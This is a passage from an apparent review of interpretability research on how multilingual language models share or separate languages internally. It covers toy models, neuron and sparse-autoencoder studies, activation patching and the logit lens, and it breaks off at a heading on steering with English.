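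Spanish text names Spanish cities more often than German text does. Suppose a network has to complete sentences about people's birthplaces with either Madrid or Berlin. Half of the sentences are in Spanish, and 80% of those name Madrid. The other half are in German, and 80% of those name Berlin. Before the network has learned anything about individual people, the best it can do without using the language is to give each city a probability of 50%. Its average error is then 1 bit. If it uses the language, it can give the likelier city 80%, and the error falls to

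−(0.8 · log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 · log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Recognising the language reduces the prediction loss by 0.28 bits before the network has learned any facts. If the two cities were equally common within each language's text, recognising the language would not reduce the loss at all.

Once the network has learned where each person was born, the language of the text no longer helps it choose the city. But by then its hidden states already differ between Spanish and German, and it may have learned the facts from those separate states. The network may then be unable to use a birthplace it learned from German text to answer a question in Spanish.

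To test this, Blum and colleagues started from a dataset with equal amounts of both languages, in which less than 10% of facts appeared in both. They added the same new facts in two ways. In the balanced version, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, each new fact was added in the language where its city or year was already more common. Recall across languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages, so models can transfer facts without any translations.

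In models trained without translations, the researchers also measured how much of the variation in hidden states came from the input language. With imbalanced data, this share grew quickly and later shrank, but it stayed larger than with balanced data, so a trace of the early shortcut remained after the shortcut was no longer needed.

Translations may help by teaching the network which sentences correspond. They may also help because they make each answer equally common in both languages, so the language becomes a weaker clue to the answer.

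### When the language is easy to recognise

In the default set-up, every word was a single token, and almost any word in a template revealed the language. Blum and colleagues switched to a tokenizer that splits text into characters, so the network had to combine many tokens to recognise the language. They trained one version with both languages in lower case and another with one language in upper case. The lower-case version consistently had the best recall across languages.

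The comparison doesn't fully isolate extractability, because the lower-case languages also shared characters, and the vocabulary experiments in the previous section suggest that shared tokens might help in themselves. A further experiment avoided this problem by using templates with no tokens in common, even within a language, so the network had to learn which templates belonged together. Adding templates made the grouping harder and substantially improved recall across languages, though the more varied wording could also have contributed.

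Transfer did not improve with ten times as many facts or ten times as much training, and using a model ten times larger or smaller made little difference. If models merged languages mainly because they lacked room, smaller models should have merged them more. But even the smallest may have had enough room for two copies of such simple facts.

### Following languages through training

Riemenschneider and Frank looked for merging in larger models by examining checkpoints of two BLOOM models (560 million and 7.1 billion parameters) and of a smaller model they trained themselves. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they collected sentences with and without it and translated them into the models' languages. They then scored each neuron by how well its activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

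At first, the best neurons for a concept differed considerably between languages, but languages came to share more of them during training. By the end, two languages in the smaller BLOOM model shared, on average, about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept. Two random sets of 500 would overlap by less than 1%, since the network has around 100,000 such neurons. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers.

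To test whether these neurons affect the output, Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to find the 500 best neurons for a concept, set them to their typical values for that concept, and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, the model wrote mostly Spanish text about the concept. At step 400,000, setting these neurons still produced text about the concept, but mostly in English.

This shows that languages can merge over time, but not that limited capacity causes the merging. The researchers didn't vary capacity while keeping everything else the same. The larger BLOOM model showed the same trends despite having over twelve times as many parameters, which is hard to explain if merging begins only when a network runs out of capacity.

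Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found little sign of an initial phase in which the model keeps languages separate. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, by transferring hidden states between translation prompts. For instance, they averaged the states for "mill" from prompts translating Spanish into English and Polish into Russian, then inserted the average into a prompt translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model answers "moulin", the French word for mill, the inserted states must carry the concept in a form that works for French, even though none of the source prompts involved French.

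Körner and colleagues tried this with 256 pairs of nouns. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as when it translated the word, even at early checkpoints. States from English-only prompts worked slightly better at first when the output was English, but equally well or worse when it was Russian or Chinese. They conclude that separate concept representations for each language did not clearly form before shared ones.

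Some of the improvement over ordinary translation had other causes. The French word "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and averaging over several languages favours the meaning they share. The inserted states also made the model less likely to copy French words like "tour" into English.

The two studies may not conflict. BLOOM trained on about 350 billion tokens in at least 400,000 steps, so by step 10,000 it had seen at most about 9 billion, assuming steps of equal size. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after roughly 48 billion tokens, and any early phase in which the languages were separate may have ended by then. The methods also differ. Languages can share a direction spread over many neurons even if the best individual neurons are different.

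BLOOM's gradual merging of languages seems harder to reconcile with the toy models, which kept languages separate however long they trained. The difference may be because the toy models learned their training facts almost perfectly, leaving little error to drive further change, while a model trained on web text always has more to learn.

### What mixed-language documents contribute

Most training documents are in one language, but the web also contains some bilingual ones, which could be what connects the languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) by removing the bilingual documents.

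The models had 1.35 billion parameters and were trained on English and either German, Spanish or French, starting from 60 billion tokens per language. About 2% of the text was in bilingual documents. Of these, 14% were parallel, 72% were code-switched, meaning they used both languages for related but different content, and 14% had no meaningful connection between the languages. The table compares models trained on all the text, on the text without bilingual documents, and on the text with only one type of bilingual document put back. Translation is measured in BLEU, and the other scores are percentages.

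| Task | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switched put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Question and answer in one language, passage in another | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| Question in one language, passage and answer in another | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, German | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
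| Choosing a plausible continuation, German | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Translation depended heavily on the parallel documents, though they made up only about 0.3% of the text. Without bilingual documents, models often failed to write in the target language. In a sample of English-to-German translations, the share in German fell from 87% to 44%. The translations that were in German were also much worse, with a BLEU score of 7.7 instead of 17.4. They tended to keep the main point but lose details, for example by translating "kids" as "Familie" (family).

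The hidden states showed a similar difference between sentences and words. In layer 12 of 24, Shao and colleagues could match 93.7% of sentences with their translations when the training data included bilingual documents, and 92.5% when it didn't. For individual words, removing the bilingual documents lowered the figure from 68.7% to 55.1% in layer 12 and from 40.7% to 19.7% in layer 6. Single-language documents were therefore enough to align the overall meaning of sentences, but they aligned individual words less well.

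The results on understanding and reasoning are weaker evidence of sharing than they may seem. Most of these tests use a single language, so a model that kept its languages completely separate could also do well on them. On one test, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, all scores were between 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The question-answering tests are more relevant because they combine two languages. Removing bilingual documents had a small and inconsistent effect on them.

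In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) also found that languages can align without added translations. They trained four English–Finnish models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with parallel text making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. The final models aligned the two languages to a similar degree on nearly all measures. Parallel text may have sped up alignment early in training, and it slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons. Under a moderately strict definition, the model trained without parallel text had 4,666 Finnish-specific neurons, and those trained with it had about 4,500.

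Mixed-language documents can matter more for aligning languages when there is little training text and the scripts differ. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the text, they had a language model translate some words or sentences within two thirds of it. Models trained on this version matched 61.4% of English and Chinese sentences with their translations, compared with 5.5% for models trained on the original text. Even without the changes, English and Dutch aligned much better than English and Chinese.

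The alignment survived further training on ordinary single-language text and extended to words that had never appeared in a foreign context. Inserting random foreign words did not produce it, so the mixed text had to make sense. Rooryck and colleagues used far more code-switching than occurs naturally. In Shao and colleagues' data, code-switched documents made up only about 1.5% of the text, and all the languages used the Latin alphabet, which may explain why those documents contributed so little.

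### From toy models to larger ones

Blum and colleagues' explanation fits some observations of larger models. In four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, they compared the vocabulary overlap between English and another language with how consistently a model answered factual questions in the two. The average correlation was 0.69, as expected if a distinctive vocabulary makes a language easier to recognise. But similar languages tend to share more vocabulary and may be easier to connect for other reasons. Overlap also explained almost none of the variation when the source language was Chinese or Japanese.

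Von Rad and colleagues found that giving each language more of its own tokens increased alignment in the early and middle layers of their one-billion-parameter models. If easy recognition keeps languages apart, this change should have reduced alignment, so the tokenizer affects more than how easily the network recognises the language. The longer tokens probably also save the network from having to assemble words from fragments. With this tokenizer, the right answer to a factual question also became readable at earlier layers.

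Alignment and transfer can also change in opposite directions. During training, von Rad and colleagues' models generally became more aligned, while the second language mostly became less helpful for predicting the first. Adding a second language made predictions in English 2.6% worse on average.

A finding that languages share a representation applies to a particular model, data mix and stage of training, and to the kind of content tested. A model trained on a single mix of text can share some kinds of content across languages but not others. One of Blum and colleagues' models recalled both years and cities perfectly within each language, but only the years perfectly across languages. Körner and colleagues could transfer common nouns between languages early in EuroLLM's training, but transferring some rare nouns almost never worked. Tests that use only common nouns, or only years, would make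 these models look more unified than they are.

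## Features and circuits that several languages use

In a single network, researchers can find a component using text in one language and test it in another. If a direction seems to mark plural nouns in English, they can strengthen it while the network writes German and check whether German plurals appear. This test can show whether the network uses what its languages have in common, which similarity measures cannot show. Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into features, and activation patching, which tests what a component does.

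### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A count of the neurons that English and Korean share would include this one, although the texts it responded to have nothing in common.

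A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for directions with a single meaning. Researchers train it on the hidden states of the network they want to study. It rewrites each hidden state x as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m·v_m + ε

where b is a constant vector, each v is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that direction in x, and ε is the part that the sum misses. There are usually several times as many directions as numbers in the hidden state. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising their sum or by allowing only a fixed number above zero. The resulting directions are called features.

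In the merged solution of the six-dimensional example, an autoencoder could learn five features, for dog, house, bread, English and French. "Dog" would activate the dog and English features, each with a strength of 1, and "chien" would activate the dog and French features. In the separated solution, no two words share a coordinate, so the autoencoder would need six features, each active in one language.

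An autoencoder can also hide sharing. It could describe the merged solution with six features too, one per word. Each word would then activate one feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, instead of two features whose strengths add up to 2. A penalty on the sum of the strengths therefore favours the six separate features, and the network would look as if it kept its languages apart. With a large vocabulary, this description needs too many features, because it uses one for every word in every language and many autoencoders have fewer than 20,000. The amount of sharing researchers find therefore depends partly on the size of their autoencoder.

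### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Take the Spanish verb "meter" (to put). After "tú" (you) the present tense is "metes", and after "yo" (I) it is "meto". Some tokenizers split these forms into "met" + "es" and "met" + "o", so the network has to choose the right ending after "met". To find out whether a particular attention head helps with this choice, a researcher can take four steps:

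1. Run the network on the prompt with "tú" and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "yo", where it should prefer "o".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the network's preference has moved back towards "es".

Let Δ be the score of "es" minus the score of "o", before the network converts scores to probabilities. Then

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_yo) / (Δ_tú − Δ_yo)

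If Δ is 4 with "tú", −2 with "yo" and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. The head's output alone restores half the difference the pronoun makes.

Patching requires a separate run for every component, which takes a long time with thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score with respect to each component. If raising a feature's strength by 1 would raise the score by 0.3, and the strength differs by 2 between the two prompts, the estimated effect is 0.6. The method works well as long as the slope stays roughly constant.

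### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for representations of grammatical concepts, such as number, gender and tense, that are shared across languages. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each model, they trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer. They also trained a separate probe for each combination of concept and language, such as one for detecting plurals in Czech.

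Attribution patching identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. The overlap between different languages' sets, measured as the number of features in both divided by the number in either, reached 50%, which corresponds to about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap between languages was similar in both models, so a balanced mix of languages does not seem necessary for such features to form.

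Next, they removed features and tested the probes again. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for the same concept in at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features from Llama-3 reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounts for most of the effect.

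Removing features relevant to only one language did much less damage. This comparison is informative because Brinkmann and colleagues chose all the features for their influence on the probes, so removing either kind should do some damage. The threshold of two languages is low, since a feature common to only Spanish and Portuguese would pass it.

The team also tested translation between English, French, German and Turkish, because a probe's performance does not show what the model uses. They picked one feature per concept and set it to a multiple of its highest normal strength while Llama-3 translated. For instance, changing the tense feature should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, whatever the target language. Changing a single feature often altered the translation as intended and rarely affected the other concepts they checked, but for some concepts it often failed.

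Brinkmann and colleagues also had to tune the strength of the interventions for each concept and language, often to values beyond any that occur naturally, and some outputs became nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. A model can apparently represent a grammatical property in a direction shared across languages without relying on that direction when it produces text.

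### The opposite of "small"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used cross-layer transcoders to trace which features influenced which others. The next section explains these transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders.

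The circuits were similar overall in all three languages but varied in their details. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. In parallel, other features tracked the language of the prompt. Together, the largeness and language features selected "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

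The researchers then replaced one part of the circuit at a time.

| Part of the circuit | Replacement | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for synonyms instead of opposites | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for "hot" instead of "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

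The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is direct evidence that the languages use them in the same way. The synonym swap did not work with the features at their normal strength, possibly because other components also contributed to the answer. The researchers set the features to six times that strength, although the answer changed at roughly four times in each language. Part of the route from "opposite" to "large" also ran through changes in which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the method could not trace.

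One simple word puzzle is little evidence of how common such circuits are, so the researchers also recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, where it was well above the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, and it was low near the input and output. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that languages share a common space in the middle layers of multilingual models.

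Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially clear for two pairs of languages with different scripts, English and Chinese, and French and Chinese. Two models are not enough to separate the effect of size from other differences in training. In the toy models of Blum and colleagues, size hardly affected the recall of facts across languages.

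In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap between languages grew as paragraphs got longer. To check whether longer texts simply contain more accidental activations, they compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences usually overlapped more, although they were not longer on average. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the first sentences usually overlapped more. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that this fuller representation has more in common across languages. If this holds, tests with single words or short sentences will tend to underestimate sharing.

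### Subject–verb agreement

Languages differ in how much of their grammar they express, so comparing them is one way to test when a model uses the same components for different languages. In Spanish, the verb changes with almost every subject. In English it changes only in the third person singular ("I speak", "she speaks"), and in Swedish it does not change with the subject. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 languages with subject-verb agreement, four without (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) and English, using six models from five families.

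Each prompt introduced a verb's present-tense conjugation and then gave a pronoun, and the model had to supply the right form. Gidi and colleagues patched every attention head as in the "meter" example and recorded its recovery score. Within each model, they then correlated the absolute values of these scores between languages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads matter to the same relative degree in both languages.

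Languages with agreement shared some of their important heads, since the average correlation between them was 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the two grammatical persons contrasted, and individual pairs of languages varied widely around these averages.

The recovery formula needs two different verb endings, so it does not work for Swedish, where "I speak" and "he speaks" have the same verb form. For comparisons that included such languages, Gidi and colleagues measured only how much patching raised the score of the correct form. Languages with agreement again resembled one another, and they resembled languages without agreement much less. Three of the four languages without agreement are Scandinavian and closely related to German and Icelandic, so family relationships are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But in languages without agreement, changing the pronoun does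 not change the answer, which leaves little for patching to restore. Their scores may be mostly noise, which would also lower the correlations. The four languages did not resemble each other much either, which fits this explanation.

English offers a better test because its verbs change form to agree with some subjects but not others. In all six models, though to varying degrees, the heads that mattered in English were more similar to those in the languages with agreement when the contrast involved the third person singular, where the English verb changes. Because this comparison stays within English, neither family relationships nor the amount of training text can explain the difference, although noisier scores for the unchanged verbs might still contribute.

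Gidi and colleagues also examined where the heads attended. In languages with agreement, the most important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without. When two languages shared an important head, the similarity between its attention in the two languages averaged 0.93. This is weak evidence that the head behaves alike in both, because the comparison used only three categories (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention went to the last. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

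Circuits were not consistently more similar in larger or instruction-tuned models. In a BLOOM model, similarity tended to rise during training, which agrees with what Riemenschneider and Frank found for concept neurons in the same model family.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied units, the individual numbers in a model's hidden states. They compared the units' activity on grammatical sentences with their activity on ungrammatical ones, such as "the parents was", and selected the 1% that differed most. Switching off units selected this way in Gemma-3-4B lowered its accuracy at recognising grammatical English sentences by about 21 percentage points on average over 67 kinds of construction. Across the seven models they studied, switching off random units lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

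Across 57 languages in the Gemma model, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46). Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Averaged over several types of agreement, English shared 10% of its agreement units with Russian and 2% with Chinese, compared with the 1% overlap expected between two random selections.

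Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested other kinds of agreement in Chinese. The units for pronoun agreement overlapped with those for English agreement only at chance level. For classifiers, which are measure words that must suit the noun, the overlap was about 4%. The evidence on overlap between languages is correlational because the team did not switch off one language's units and test the model on another.

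Both studies suggest that a model uses the same components for agreement in different languages to the extent that the languages have similar grammar. A researcher who has studied agreement in English should not expect to find the same components used for Chinese. In Russian, the third person singular would be the best place to start looking for them.

### Neurons and features for one language

Other studies look for components that serve a single language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a widely used score for this purpose, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, the researcher estimates the probability p that its activity exceeds zero on text in each language. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives shares q₁ to q_L for L languages, and the score is their entropy:

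LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_L ln q_L)

A low score means that the neuron is active mainly for a few languages. Suppose there are four languages, and a neuron is active on 35% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of the other three. Its shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and its score is 0.94. If it were equally active in all four, the score would be ln 4, or 1.39.

Researchers typically select the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons, leaving out those that are rarely active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that this selection can include neurons that several languages share. A neuron that is equally active in French and Spanish and silent in the other two languages scores ln 2, or 0.69. This is lower than the mainly French neuron's score, so the shared neuron counts as more specific, even though it could represent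 the same content in two languages.

Researchers can use language-specific neurons to steer which language a model writes in (earlier work reviewed in Bogdanov and Huang, 2026, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*). Blocking late experts, as Chen and colleagues did, had a similar effect on a larger scale.

These effects are compatible with shared circuits for content. In the "small" experiment, the language features could also change while the rest of the circuit stayed the same. But some components for single languages do more than choose the output language. For example, certain early experts were necessary for Qwen3 to interpret Swahili problems. A shared circuit helps little with a language if the model does not first convert that language's text into a form the circuit can use.

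Some components that appear to detect a language may instead detect its writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy score to autoencoder features as well as neurons, and concludes that the models encode script more than linguistic structure. For Thai or Greek, which have scripts of their own, researchers cannot tell from activity alone whether a component detects the language or its letters. They could try to separate the two by writing the same sentence in another script.

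Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* sorts features by language and script. It uses autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on layer 28 of Tiny Aya, a 36-layer model with 3.35 billion parameters built for more than 70 languages. In the general version of the model, about 76% of the features were active across many languages and scripts. About 6% were specific to one script and 1.4% to one language, and the remaining 16% fit none of these groups.

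Differences in activity between languages badly distorted the first count of language-specific features. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so 752 of the 941 features that seemed specific to one language belonged to Irish. After the researchers corrected for these differences, 226 features remained, 93 of them Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. The cause of Irish's high activity is unknown. The large share of universal features is also uncertain, because the autoencoder activated about twice as many features per token as intended, and weak, widespread activity can make a feature look universal.

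In some models, languages become easier to distinguish in later layers. In *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Basirat (2025) measured how much the hidden states reduce uncertainty about a text's language, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (no uncertainty left). This score rose with depth in BLOOM and mGPT. In plots of BLOOM's upper layers, nouns and verbs formed clusters within each language's own region. Basirat takes this as evidence that the models develop a separate feature space for each language.

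As with the language probes described earlier, languages can share directions even when the model's activations show which language is being used. If the language markers are strong, a plot could place French and English words in separate regions even if the same direction distinguished nouns from verbs in both. To test whether the direction is shared, researchers could train a probe for nouns in one language and test it in the other, or change the direction and observe the output.

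### Swapping features that look shared

If a feature has the same role in two languages, its strength in one should be a good substitute for its strength in the other. Bogdanov and Huang tested this with school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They studied five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. For every layer they examined, they trained an autoencoder that described each hidden state with up to 128 active features.

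They then took two hidden states, for example one from the German solution to a problem and one from the French solution, equally far from the end of the reasoning. For every feature active in both, they replaced the German strength with the French one. They left the other features unchanged, along with the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder could not describe, and let the model continue. If the feature strengths were interchangeable, the model's next-token prediction should hardly change.

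The table shows how many active features two languages shared and how often the swap changed the model's most likely next token. The ranges cover different layers.

| Model | Active features shared | Most likely token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–51% | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

In the fifth model, Phi-3-mini, languages shared between 1% and 17% of active features. Sharing increased with depth in both Qwen models, while in Gemma it was high in every layer studied. The four model families differ in architecture and training data, so the cause of these differences is unclear.

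Gemma seemed to share nearly everything between the two languages, yet swapping features changed its predictions the most. This is partly because the swap replaced about 115 features in Gemma and about 7 in Llama. Per swapped feature, the predicted probabilities changed by a similar amount in the two models. Even so, a feature can evidently be active in both languages at strengths that are not interchangeable.

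Language may not have caused the disturbance. The models solved each problem independently in every language, so the German and French texts could differ in wording and in the order of steps. The fair comparison would be a swap between two different English solutions to the same problem, but Bogdanov and Huang had only one solution per problem and language. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of language from random variation between solutions. However, strengths from the same problem usually disturbed the model less than strengths from a different problem, so the shared features carried some information about the content.

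Bogdanov and Huang trained a second autoencoder for each layer to give similar features to all texts about the same problem. These autoencoders made the languages look more alike by CKA in nearly every layer, but they reduced the disturbance per swapped feature in only 39 of the 78 layers tested, and in none of Gemma's. An autoencoder can therefore be trained to find similarity that the underlying model does not use.

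The features shared most consistently across languages were mainly about the structure of the solution, marking the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer. Many were concentrated just before the answer. High overlap on such texts is weak evidence that the model calculates in the same way in each language.

The low figure for Llama seems to contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, who found substantial overlap in a larger Llama model. They used an autoencoder trained on 250 million tokens of general text and compared the features most relevant to one grammatical concept. Bogdanov and Huang compared all the features active at one position, and they trained their Llama autoencoders on solutions to only 60 problems, minus those held out for testing. Two languages could share a plural feature even if most of their other active features differed. The proportion of features that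 a model's languages share therefore depends on which features researchers count and which text they use.

### Applying English findings to other languages

Researchers often develop interpretability tools in English and hope they will work in other languages. A probe trained in English can fail in another language even if both languages use the same direction. Suppose a truthfulness probe gives true English statements a score of 3 and false ones a score of 1, and classifies everything above 2 as true. If French text raises every score by 2, true French statements score 5 and false ones 3. The probe then classifies every French statement as true, although the direction separates true from false as well as it does in English. A researcher could fix this by adjusting the threshold with a few French examples. If French used a different direction, no threshold would help. Accuracy in French alone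 does not distinguish between these two failures.

Some tools that work in one language also work in others. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues in which probes that read statements off a model's hidden states also worked in Spanish. They also cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues on preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Preference tuning against toxic text in one language also made the model less toxic in others. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that shared features help to explain these results, and that other interventions may generalise in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from a change in behaviour across languages which components the training altered. Spanish is also an easy test, since it is related to English, uses the same alphabet and has a lot of training text.

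In the antonym experiment, steering with features from English prompts worked in French and Chinese at about the same strength. In the translation experiment, one feature could change the grammar of several languages, but the right strength depended on the language. A researcher who finds a steering direction in English may therefore be able to use it in German but still need German examples to decide how strongly to apply it.

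For languages with little data, the evidence is much weaker, partly because of how researchers select their material. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that a model got right and verbs whose forms differ in just the last token. Of their 34 languages, Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh had too few prompts left in every model. Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya-23 was built for, and for the translation test they kept only sentences that Llama-3 handled correctly. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model solved in all six of their languages, which left 60 of 250 for Llama. None of the six is a small language. These filters make sense for studying how a model does something it can do, but the results describe languages and examples where the model succeeds, and sharing may well be lower where it fails.

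An autoencoder's training text limits which features it can find. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English text and checked that it could reconstruct hidden states from other languages. But it had little chance to learn features that never occur in English, so it may make the languages seem to have more in common than they do. Cohere Labs used a balanced mix of 61 languages that left out six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu). It warns that its autoencoders cannot represent these languages, which matters most for the version of Tiny Aya adapted to Africa and West Asia.

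A feature can also be active in a language that the model handles poorly. The general version of Tiny Aya sometimes invents facts in fluent Thai. In one answer, it described Ayutthaya, a former Thai capital, as an Indian television actress. Across 30 Thai answers, the activity of the Thai features had almost no correlation with answer quality (0.05), though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41). The features became less active when the model switched to another language, so their activity seems to indicate that the model is writing Thai but is little guide to whether what it writes is true.

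## Whether the shared representation is English

English makes up most of the training text of many multilingual models, so a representation that their languages share may not be neutral between them. The network might learn a representation of meaning that is equally close to every language, or it might reuse its English representations for other languages, so that a French question is converted internally into something like its English translation. In the second case, English would be a pivot language, which people often describe as the model "thinking in English".

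These views lead to different predictions. If the shared representation is neutral, no language's words should stand out in the middle layers, and a direction found in French text should work as well as one found in English text. A network trained without English should develop a similar shared space. If the network reuses English, English words should appear in the middle layers whatever the input language, and directions found in English text should work best. In a network trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese should have this role instead. Both views are consistent with the shared features that Brinkmann and colleagues and Anthropic found, since English features reused for French would be active in both languages.

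### The logit lens

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To predict the next token, a model multiplies the last layer's hidden state, h, by the unembedding matrix U, which contains the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(U·h)

Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's final output step to a middle layer and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This method, called the logit lens, needs no extra training.

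Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that was still about 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. They wrote prompts with an obvious next word that belonged to only one language. One translation prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower). Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence.

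For "fleur", the middle layers gave the highest probability to "flower", and the Chinese word became the most probable only near the end. This was the usual pattern in the translation and gap-filling tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, although English was neither the source nor the target language, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last few layers.

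When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains this, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. The model seems to pass through English more briefly when a language has its own token for a word.

### A bias towards English words

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" that is not itself English, but in which concepts lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates its input into English. They also measured how strongly the hidden states pointed towards the output vectors in general. In the largest model, this measure was only about 20% of its value for a typical output vector until around layer 70 of 80, then rose to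 about 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the next word.

The lens can exaggerate a small bias of this kind. Suppose a hidden state is 10e₁, which represents the concept "dog" without any language marker. If the output vector is 1.2e₁ + e₄ for "dog" and e₁ + e₅ for "chien", the two words score 12 and 10. After the softmax, "dog" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "chien", a split of roughly 88% to 12% between the two words. The lens would show an English word even though the hidden state contains no English marker.

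The lens can only output vocabulary entries, so even a concept that isn't tied to any language appears as a token from some language. It also misses information that doesn't affect the current scores. For example, adding a large seventh coordinate that no output vector used wouldn't change the ranking of the words, even if later layers depended on that coordinate.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) illustrates how ambiguous decoded words can be. For a music recording with an English prompt, words for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian appeared in the middle layers. Across 948 clips, 52.6% of the top words were English and 38.5% were Chinese, although the inputs were in English. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model represents a language-neutral concept, which the lens decodes as the nearest token. The English words decoded from Llama-2 could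 also be the nearest tokens to language-neutral concepts.

### Steering with English

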